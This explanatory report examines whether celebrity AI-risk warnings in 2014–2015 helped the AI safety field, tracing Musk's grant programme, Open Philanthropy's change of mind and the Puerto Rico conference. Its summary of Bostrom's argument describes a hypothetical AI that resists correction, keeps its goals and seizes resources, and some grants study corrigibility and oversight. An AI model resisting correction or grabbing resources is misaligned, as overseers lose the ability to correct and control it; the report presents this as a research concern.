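# Whether Celebrity Messengers Helped or Hurt the AI Safety Cause in 2014–2015

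## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the field they reached

Between April 2014 and January 2015, several famous people warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking; Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. None of them did AI research. A celebrity messenger is someone like them, whose warning gets attention because of fame earned in another field.

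A small field of people was already working on the danger the celebrities described. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2014 people in the field worried mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every area. They regarded it as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. After the warnings, they received money and attention, but also a good deal of mockery. People inside and outside the field still disagree about whether the celebrities helped it.

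### The field in mid-2014

Fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014, according to *An Astounding Year*, a July 2015 progress report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending for 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. MIRI had its own technical agenda, which involved little deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI. FHI worked mainly on broad questions of strategy. The total leaves out computer scientists who worked on verifying and controlling software for other reasons, so it covers only a self-described community and understates the work that might have proved relevant. Even so, it was far smaller than the sum of about $650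 million that Google paid for a single AI company, DeepMind, in January 2014, as the MIT physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017).

Two other institutes had barely started. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. Nerlich (2023), surveying the British press in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found that some tabloids promptly nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies. The coverage therefore featured killer robots before the celebrities could have affected the topic's image. Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the first half of 2014, with a promise from Tallinn of up to $100,000 a year.

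That July, FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence*, the field's main statement of its case. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) clearly summarizes the reasoning. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, though he allows for much earlier or later dates. Machines might not stay at that level for long, because people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, which they can't do with brains. He models the speed of improvement as optimization power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard further improvement is). Once the system can do AI research itself, it adds to that effort, and one project might then pull far ahead of all its rivals. Two further claims make this prospect dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of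 intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give an agent reason to keep itself running, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. Together, they mean that a system with a slightly wrong goal could resist correction and take what people need to live. Bostrom concludes that designers have to get the goals right beforehand, and that most of the obvious ways of doing so fail.

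Critics challenged the middle step of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools and can't be improved in any single place, so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology greatly speeds its progress, which weakens the step from more effort to explosive growth. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI progress. Brundage, who reports all three objections, thinks Bostrom showed only that the explosion was possible and worth studying.

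The case for concern also assumed less than many people supposed. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, addressed common misreadings in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start early because they thought the problem would take decades to solve. They worried that a system would use every available resource for its goal and kill people as a side effect, not that machines would become conscious and malicious. Muehlhauser also cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who on average gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 8% and an "on balance good" outcome 40%.

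### The warnings in order

The first warning appeared before Bostrom's book. Hawking, Tegmark, the physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an opinion article that took the Hollywood film *Transcendence* as its starting point. It ran in the Huffington Post in April 2014, and Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously* on 22 April. The British version, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, followed on 1 May. The four wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the question outside four non-profit institutes, which they named as CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Tegmark and his co-founders celebrated FLI's incorporation later, on 23 May.

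Russell's involvement meant that the famous voices were never only outsiders. He was a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and he had begun to raise the problem in 2013. Anyone who dismissed the article as physicists straying from their subject had to overlook one of its four authors. The Independent made that easy by naming only Hawking in its headline.

Musk followed on 2 August 2014 (3 August in some time zones), when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the boot loader (the small program that starts a larger one) for digital superintelligence.

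At a symposium at MIT on Friday 24 October, Musk said the line that people remembered, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Kedmey (2014) reported it the following Monday in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. In the longer extract in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, which is milder in places, Musk guesses that AI is probably the biggest existential threat and leans towards some national or international regulation. According to Tegmark, who was at the event, Musk had talked about space exploration for an hour and made the remark at the very end, in answer to a student's off-topic question.

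Hawking's best-known sentence comes from an interview the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014, in which he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the interviewer had asked about the new software that helped him to speak, which used a simple form of AI. Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes him more fully. He first praised existing AI as very useful, then explained in two sentences that he feared a machine that redesigns itself faster and faster while humans evolve slowly, which is the intelligence explosion Bostrom described.

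Gates spoke last and most calmly. On 28 January 2015, he took questions from the public on Reddit (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied (Quartz, *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*). He expected machines to do many jobs first, with good results if people managed the change well, and to become a concern a few decades later. He added that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. One such person was Eric Horvitz, a senior member of Microsoft's research arm, who had played down the danger a few days earlier, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

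Three of these warnings were answers to other people's questions, so they look less like a campaign than they do in a list. Yet Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* attributes the statements of Gates, Hawking and Musk to an initiative of Tegmark's. This is partly right for Hawking, since the spring article was FLI's first project. It is wrong for Musk's August tweet by Tegmark's account, because Tegmark approached Musk only after reading it. Musk had agreed to advise FLI by October, so it is harder to say whether his MIT remark was part of the initiative. Gates named Musk in his answer and did not mention Tegmark.

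The field influenced the celebrities, though in more than one way. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted in May that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. CSER wrote in October that Musk had joined the same board several months earlier, possibly before his tweet, which recommended a book. A few little-known researchers had persuaded some very well-known people, who then repeated the conclusion to an audience the researchers could not reach.

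### Speaker, signatory, donor, founder

A famous person can do different things for a cause, with different effects. A speaker draws attention but has little control over what becomes of it. Most reports of Musk's talk left out the hour he spent on rockets and kept his remark about a demon. Short remarks also leave out the reasoning behind them. Gates still mentioned the long time scale, and Hawking mentioned that AI could improve itself, but Musk's image suggests an evil spirit, which is close to the misreading Muehlhauser was trying to correct.

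A signatory lends a name to a text that someone else drafted, so the organisers can keep it sober even if the famous name ends up in the headline. Hawking and Musk signed the open letter on AI research that came out of FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and in July 2015 they signed another FLI letter, against autonomous weapons. A seat on an advisory board works in much the same way.

The donor's contribution depends least on fame. Musk's $10 million gift for safety research would have paid for the same projects if he had given it anonymously, although fewer researchers might have heard about the grants and applied. Tallinn had been funding similar work with far less publicity. Musk had both money and fame, so crediting his fame with everything his money bought confuses the two.

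A founder creates an organisation with its own staff and interests, which may operate for decades and act in ways the founder comes to oppose. Musk became a founder in December 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI. In these months, Gates only spoke and recommended Bostrom's book, while Hawking spoke, signed and advised. Only Musk filled all four roles, so any overall judgement of the celebrities depends heavily on him.

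### What would count as help or harm

The warnings helped if they left the world better placed to keep advanced AI under control than it would have been had these people said and given nothing. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, but one can look for research that would not otherwise exist, able people who took up the problem sooner, or governments that acted on it. The warnings hurt if they drove away researchers who might have listened, tied the subject to science fiction or to a political camp, or sped up the technology that the speakers feared. Bigger budgets at MIRI or FHI are weak evidence of help, since an institute can grow on publicity while the problem stays as hard as before. The effects also have no common unit. The same phrase may win over a newspaper reader and annoy a machine learning researcher, and it is far from obvious how many such readers make up for one such researcher.

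Dates alone cannot show what effect the celebrities had, because too much happened at once. Deep learning had been advancing quickly since 2012, Google had bought DeepMind, Russell was already speaking out, Bostrom's book was on sale, and FLI spent most of 2014 preparing its conference. AI safety spending roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, but the AI Impacts estimate attributes the growth mostly to MIRI and the first researchers in industry. It assumes that the researchers who won grants from Musk's gift spent nothing until 2016. MIRI's donors may have given more because Musk and Hawking had made the subject respectable, or because they had read Bostrom, and the spending totals are consistent with either explanation.

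Participants know things that nobody else does, but they also have reasons to tell the story in a certain way. MIRI published its account of the year the day before a fundraiser. It named the Puerto Rico conference as the turning point and told long-standing supporters that much of the momentum plausibly went back to early work of the kind they had funded. Tegmark writes that the spring article, his own organisation's first project, helped to ignite the public debate. Both claims could still be true, but they come from people who needed the year to have been a success. The researchers who resented the publicity also had a reputation to defend. Such witnesses are more reliable on who contacted whom than on which events mattered, and they are most reliable when what they say goes against their own interest. Tegmark, for example, writes that he learned of Musk's interest in AI risk from a tweet,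 although Scientific American was ready to let him take credit for it.

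## Money for research

Musk promised FLI $10 million for AI safety research five months after the tweet that led Tegmark to contact him. The pledge was nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. No other celebrity contribution can be traced as clearly from the donor, through a public competition, to named researchers.

### The gift and the competition

FLI made the gift public on 15 January 2015. Musk had announced it ten days earlier, at the end of the Puerto Rico conference, according to FLI's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. By this account, the experts persuaded the celebrity. The organisers gave the same account in July, when they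 named the winners in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. They had an interest in doing so, since a gift inspired by experts sounds more respectable than one inspired by Musk's own fears. But Musk had been worried for months by then, and CSER (2015) announced the gift as coming from one of its own advisers, so the conference probably did more to give him something to fund than to make him worry.

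Tallinn, whom few newspaper readers had heard of, had paid by himself for the Puerto Rico conference that led to Musk's $10 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 5% of it on conferences. Most of that 5% went on Puerto Rico, so the meeting probably cost about $145,000 or a little less.

FLI then invited proposals for about $6 million of the money. Another funder, Open Philanthropy, followed the competition closely and later joined it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its 2015 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the topics FLI suggested. In computer science, these were verification (proving that a system has the properties its designers specified), validity (making sure that a system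 that meets its specification does not cause harm), security against tampering, and human control of a running system. Lawyers, economists and ethicists could also apply, with projects on liability, autonomous weapons or unemployment.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that about 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, and awarded roughly one-sixteenth of the money requested.

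Open Philanthropy programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to turn down promising work. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. It settled on $1,186,000 after attending the final review meeting in late June.

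The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given different totals for this round. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, while *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page on its current website, gives $6.5 million. The annual report also itemises all 37 awards, which add up to $6,704,830. This is the best figure to use because anyone can check it. The mean award was therefore about $181,000, or about $145,000 without one very large award. The median was $125,000.

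Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million. If he and Open Philanthropy both paid their maximum, he supplied 83% of the money. If Open Philanthropy paid in full and Musk covered only the rest of the itemised total, he paid about $5.5 million, or 82%.

### Who received it

| Recipient | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI strategy and policy |
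| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Value alignment and moral reasoning in machines |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | $275,000 | Safety and ethical limits in collective decisions |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting when an AI system is failing |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence with human interests |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring human values from behaviour |
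| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Oversight by a predicted human judgement |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | AI Impacts, a project on AI forecasting |

Christiano's small grant funded one of the more direct attempts to solve the problem of control. A system that asks a person to approve every decision is safe but slow and expensive, while one that pursues a goal on its own is efficient but dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed a system that would predict what a human overseer would decide and do that without asking. It could fail by predicting the overseer badly or by facing decisions too complicated for the overseer to judge, and he planned to study both problems.

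Several other projects dealt with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Evans worked on algorithms that infer what people want from their choices. Such algorithms usually assume that people choose optimally, so they would mistake a procrastinator's delays for a preference, and Evans wanted ones that allow for such lapses. Dietterich worked on what he called "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers never anticipated. His system would rule out unsafe actions before choosing the most useful of the rest, and it would ask people for help in situations it couldn't handle. At MIRI, Fallenstein's team planned simple models of "corrigible" agents, which do not resist when programmers try to correct their goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts such resistance.

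The institutes that had been doing this work before the warnings received different amounts from the programme. Bostrom's centre received 22% of the money, or half a million dollars a year over three years, when his institute's whole budget in 2013 had been about $1 million. MIRI's two grants came to just under $300,000, less than 5% of the total. The smaller grant, together with $8,700 from FHI, paid for only one part-time researcher until September 2016 and a few extras, according to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

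Most of the remaining money went to academics with no previous ties to these institutes. Dietterich was president of the main American association for AI research, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was a past president, and Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. Open Philanthropy considered this the first set of grants meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and valued it largely for that reason. But some projects had little to do with losing control of advanced AI. One concerned AI threats to the financial system, another the move to an AI economy, and a third human control over weapons. They may well have been worth funding, but someone worried only about superintelligence should count much less than $6.7 million as money for that problem.

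### Flaws in the programme

Open Philanthropy was happy with the outcome but listed many faults in its write-up. FLI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, so it is more likely to understate the faults than exaggerate them.

Some of the trouble came from a condition on Musk's gift, which required FLI to pay the money out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. FLI was choosing all the projects at the start, and most applicants wanted about the same sum each year. A one-year project therefore used part of the first year's $2 million and left a corresponding amount unassigned in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's money could cover the shorter projects, and Lempel helped to rework about ten budgets, partly to fit the three-year schedule. The condition may be part of the reason the awards fell $480,000 short of what the two funders had offered. It also meant that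 researchers with three-year projects received a series of one-year grants, which made it harder to plan and to hire.

The budgets were also small. FLI told finalists, on the advice of its expert reviewers, that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Twelve of the 37 awards were below that amount, three of them by $1,600 or less. Many projects were to run for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy later noted that this was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

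The long proposals and modest sums probably drove away some of the best applicants. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, though they stayed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask why, but it suspected that the budgets were partly to blame. It thought the withdrawals might also explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project, Fuxin Li's at Georgia Tech, was about predicting when such a network will be wrong. The gap was unfortunate because MIRI's agenda had little to do with deep learning either.

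FLI also had trouble communicating. Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible, or whether they should negotiate with their universities over a 15% limit on overhead costs. Open Philanthropy felt that FLI's estimate of the number of high-quality first-round proposals had led it to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found. It attributed this to FLI's awkward position of asking it for money while also advising it on how much money the field could use. Musk's fame had little to do with any of these faults. He imposed the payment schedule as a donor, and most of the other faults look like the mistakes of a volunteer organisation working in a hurry.

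### What the projects produced

About eighteen months after the projects began, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per award, and had organised or joined 87 workshops, according to FLI figures that Open Philanthropy quoted. These figures indicate that the researchers were working, but don't measure how much of the work was new or useful.

Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, thought four of the projects funded with Musk's money were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme. These 13 projects, about a third of the total, are the best case for Musk's money. Eight awards went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing as much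 good as possible, who would probably have done something similar anyway. Six went to policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen to fund, and some of those might also have gone ahead regardless. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these verdicts. He had also helped FLI run the competition, so any bias would probably be in its favour.

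About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's contribution. By their first annual reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Earlier in the process, Amodei had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten of them did, and four of those won grants.

The experience left Open Philanthropy more worried about relabelling, where researchers describe work they already planned to do as AI safety to get a grant. The same worry applies to the 300 applications. They show that many researchers would accept money for safety research, which was far from obvious in 2014, but some applicants may have been more interested in the funding than in safety.

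There may also have been indirect effects. Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI supported a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016, held by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had encouraged a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but said it had no specific information about a link.

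The Future of Life Institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on whatever areas proved most promising. By February 2017 it had announced a second round of grants. Its later grants funded work on teaching AI systems to understand individual preferences and on discouraging research groups from entering a dangerous race.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

A large gift can attract other donors by making a cause respectable, or put them off by making their money seem unnecessary. Open Philanthropy is the best-documented case and the most important, since it went on to spend far more on AI safety than Musk had given to FLI.

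Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had been a well-known sceptic and published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. Four years later, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled being troubled most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He took this to mean that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that they expected advanced AI to consist of tools that people consult, rather than agents that choose and carry out actions themselves.

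Karnofsky's confidence in this began to slip in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked in AI. He came to think that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger and were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy opened an investigation in January 2014, three months before the first celebrity warning. By the end of April it had interviewed Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. In June, before Musk's tweet about nukes, Karnofsky wrote that the neglect of the subject was probably unjustified and that, if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

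Karnofsky describes the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic change. He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. He mentions the positive attention it received from public figures, but also gives several other reasons. Russell agreed that getting machines to share human values was a problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, none of the researchers he read used his own argument about tools, and he heard from friends that many of Bostrom's points were new to people in the field. Famous readers could make the book's success more surprising, but they could not tell him whether the experts had a good reply, which was his main question.

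In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update". (GiveWell is the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, from which Open Philanthropy grew.) The open letter had made it fairly clear that a wide range of experts thought the risks deserved research. The effect of Musk's gift, mentioned in the same passage, was ambiguous. Open Philanthropy prefers causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and $10 million was a lot for a field this small. GiveWell wrote that it was unsure which opportunities would remain after Musk's commitment. It ranked AI below biosecurity, its top priority, and planned to watch what FLI funded and what gaps were left. Karnofsky later recalled fearing that the cause had stopped being promising just as he came to see the case for it.

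Musk's gift had made Open Philanthropy hesitate in March, but by about May the competition had shown that there was room for more funding. Lempel and Amodei had read the applications and could see that good proposals would go unfunded even with Musk's $6 million. The gift also gave Open Philanthropy a way into the field. Dewey had worked on the competition for FLI before he became the officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's own AI grants.

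In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the subject a major priority. Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the field was still highly neglected. Musk was by then putting his effort and significant funding into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. His two other reasons did not depend on anything a celebrity had said. He had come to think that AI powerful enough to transform society had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and that researchers already had useful technical problems to work on.

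In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky's public summary of his reasons, he mentions the reception of Bostrom's book and the conference, but no celebrities. Vanity may have played some part in this, because hardly anyone likes to say that a celebrity changed their mind. But the interviews and the June note from 2014 support his account. They show that he was already well on the way to changing his mind before Musk, Gates or the BBC's interview with Hawking could have influenced him. At most, fame plausibly made the book's reception a little more impressive and, through Musk's programme, gave Open Philanthropy its first large opportunity sooner.

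Evidence on smaller donors is thin. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, a post written for such donors, judged that Bostrom's new centre had enough money for at least the rest of 2016, so some of them may have given elsewhere. The investor Peter Thiel apparently made his last donations to the field in 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, but no evidence links his departure to Musk's arrival. MIRI reported in July 2015 that CSER had received several large grants and could begin hiring. In 2017, MIRI received donations from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency.

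### How much money came from fame

AI Impacts has the best yearly figures for the period. It assumes that FLI's grantees spent 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If so, the programme contributed roughly $2.5 million of its itemised total of $6.7 million in 2016 and $2.1 million in 2017.

| Year | Spending on AI safety | Of which the 2015 grants, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | none |
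| 2015 | $3.28 million | none |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $2.5 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $2.1 million |

By this estimate, the programme paid for more than a third of the field's spending in 2016 and accounted for most of that year's growth. It paid for about a fifth of the $22 million spent over the four years, and Musk's own contribution paid for about a sixth. These shares are slightly too high because AI Impacts left near-term policy work out of its totals, and a few of the grants funded such work. The timing of the spending is also uncertain. FLI paid grantees about $2.6 million in 2015, but AI Impacts assumes that university administrations took months to pass the money on.

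Most of the remaining growth came from other sources, especially companies. AI Impacts estimated that each industry researcher cost about $300,000 a year, and several people moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Each move raised total spending considerably, even if the researcher kept doing the same work, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research.

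Nobody has continued this series using the same method, and company spending on safety is now very hard to separate from ordinary product development. Figures for individual funders give some idea of the change. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, and a fund that Tallinn largely finances spent about $30 million. Their combined spending was about seven times the 2017 forecast for the entire field. TNW reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving had directed about $7 billion since 2014 across all its causes, from global health to farm animals.

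Celebrity probably accounts for little of this. Musk's contribution of about $5.5 million to the first round came from his wealth, not his fame. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because the competition existed and had too little money, which would also have been true with an unknown donor. Fame may have brought in more or better applicants, but nobody seems to have asked them, and an open letter signed by leading AI researchers, together with several million dollars, would have attracted plenty of academics anyway.

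The effect on timing is harder to estimate. If Musk's programme brought Open Philanthropy's commitment forward by even a year, the extra spending could eventually be worth more than the gift itself. The programme gave Open Philanthropy proposals to read, a first grant to make and its future programme officer. But Open Philanthropy had been investigating the subject since January 2014 and probably would have found something to fund within a year or two. On this evidence, Musk's donation deserves credit for a substantial part of the field's budget in 2016 and 2017 and for getting money to mainstream academics early, but his fame deserves little of that credit. Most of the later philanthropic money came from Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, none of whom the public would have recognised as it did Musk or Hawking.

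## Researchers' willingness to discuss the risk

Donors can only fund research that somebody is willing to do, and in 2014 some AI researchers who worried about superintelligence kept their concerns to themselves. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) repeats a speaker's story from a later FLI meeting. A postdoc hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. The story is second-hand and a little too neat, but Tallinn remembered a similar climate. In the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said probably the most important change of the previous eight years was that people could now discuss at least some version of AI safety in public "without being ostracized".

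MIRI and FLI both date the change to the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. If famous people caused the change, their influence should show in how the meeting worked and in what the guests did afterwards.

### A conference without reporters

The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept it quiet until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, and admitted no journalists. Under the rules in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nobody could share a guest's talk or remarks without that guest's permission. This is stricter than the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. A professor could therefore discuss superintelligence seriously without the discussion appearing in the press. But there is no public record of who disagreed, so accounts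 of the meeting depend on those who chose to talk about it.

None of the celebrities was on the eleven-person committee that planned the programme. Its members included Rossi, Russell, Russell's textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of DeepMind. Two other members, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell, had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the main American AI association in 2008 and 2009, about five years before the first celebrity warning. Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson were the only members from outside AI.

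About 80 people came. The group photograph includes Musk but not Hawking or Gates. It also doesn't include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, though Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever is in it. At least 18 of those pictured worked for MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI or had founded one of them, so more than a fifth of the attendees were already concerned about the risk. Most of the others were AI researchers, company founders, economists or lawyers, and Google sent its general counsel.

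Only one of the five three-hour sessions was mainly about losing control of AI. The first morning was an overview, in which Russell spoke about the long-term future after talks on law, economics and the route to human-level AI. That afternoon's session was about AI's effect on jobs. On Sunday morning the guests discussed when and how someone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about machines' goals until the four o'clock session on the intelligence explosion, where Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. Monday's session was about the law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

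FLI used much the same arrangement at its next conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017. A guest joked on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area. The guest was sympathetic, but his joke suggests that researchers might still have wanted an excuse for being at an event with Musk.

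Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", a phrase from *Life 3.0* quoted by SuperSummary. People who disagree about how worried to be can still agree on projects worth starting. Tegmark (2015) made the same point in *Let's Get Prepared!*, where he argued that the interesting question about AI was what people do about it rather than what they think about it. This was a sensible approach to a sceptical audience. It also meant that the organisers didn't need to find out how many guests believed in the danger, and they published no poll.

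### A letter that was easy to sign

The best-known product of the weekend was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Most of it is good news. The signatories describe steady progress in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving cars, and explain that once small improvements are worth large sums, they attract investment that leads to further progress. They call the potential benefits huge and mention an end to disease and poverty. They then recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and explain this goal in one clause, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

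The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and its strongest word for danger is "pitfalls". A month earlier Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Musk had talked about summoning a demon. Someone who dismissed both men's warnings could still sign the letter, because it asked only for agreement that AI should work as intended and that this needed research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a complaint about alarming headlines, described even the letter's most ominous passage as "not ominous at all".

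The authorship of the accompanying list of research topics is clearer than that of the letter. Dewey, then at FHI, drafted the list with Russell and Tegmark, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015). They were still revising it on 23 January, the date on one version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), and they presented its contents as examples, not a complete programme. *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). The ten names in that byline are also the first ten on FLI's list of signatories, in the same order, so the byline may reflect the order of signatories rather than who wrote the letter. All ten were AI researchers or founders of AI companies.

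The list of topics went further than the letter. MIRI had written a series of papers on its technical agenda for the conference and was pleased that the list cited its past work extensively. So a signatory who agreed only that AI should do what people want also lent some support to research that many in the field considered eccentric. Signatories could have read the list before signing, but it's unlikely that all of them did.

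A guest's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) confirms that the letter circulated at the conference. In his Sunday afternoon talk, Tallinn called it the letter "many of you signed" and thanked those who had. Musk had apparently not yet announced his $10 million gift, so it can't explain those signatures, though he was there in person. Conn wrote that essentially everyone had signed by the end of the conference.

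By 11 January the signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) put the total a week later at more than 4,000, and an editor's note to the printed version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put it at nearly 7,000. FLI now gives 11,251. The jump in mid-January coincided with the press coverage and the news of Musk's gift, so famous names probably attracted many of the new signatories. The later totals are a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers.

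Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, although, judging by the photograph, none of them had been in Puerto Rico. Norvig, Sutskever, Dietterich, Mitchell, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, as did Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Hawking and Musk are further down FLI's list of prominent signatories, among the philosophers and entrepreneurs. Gates is not on the list, and neither is Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu and was one of the best-known sceptics.

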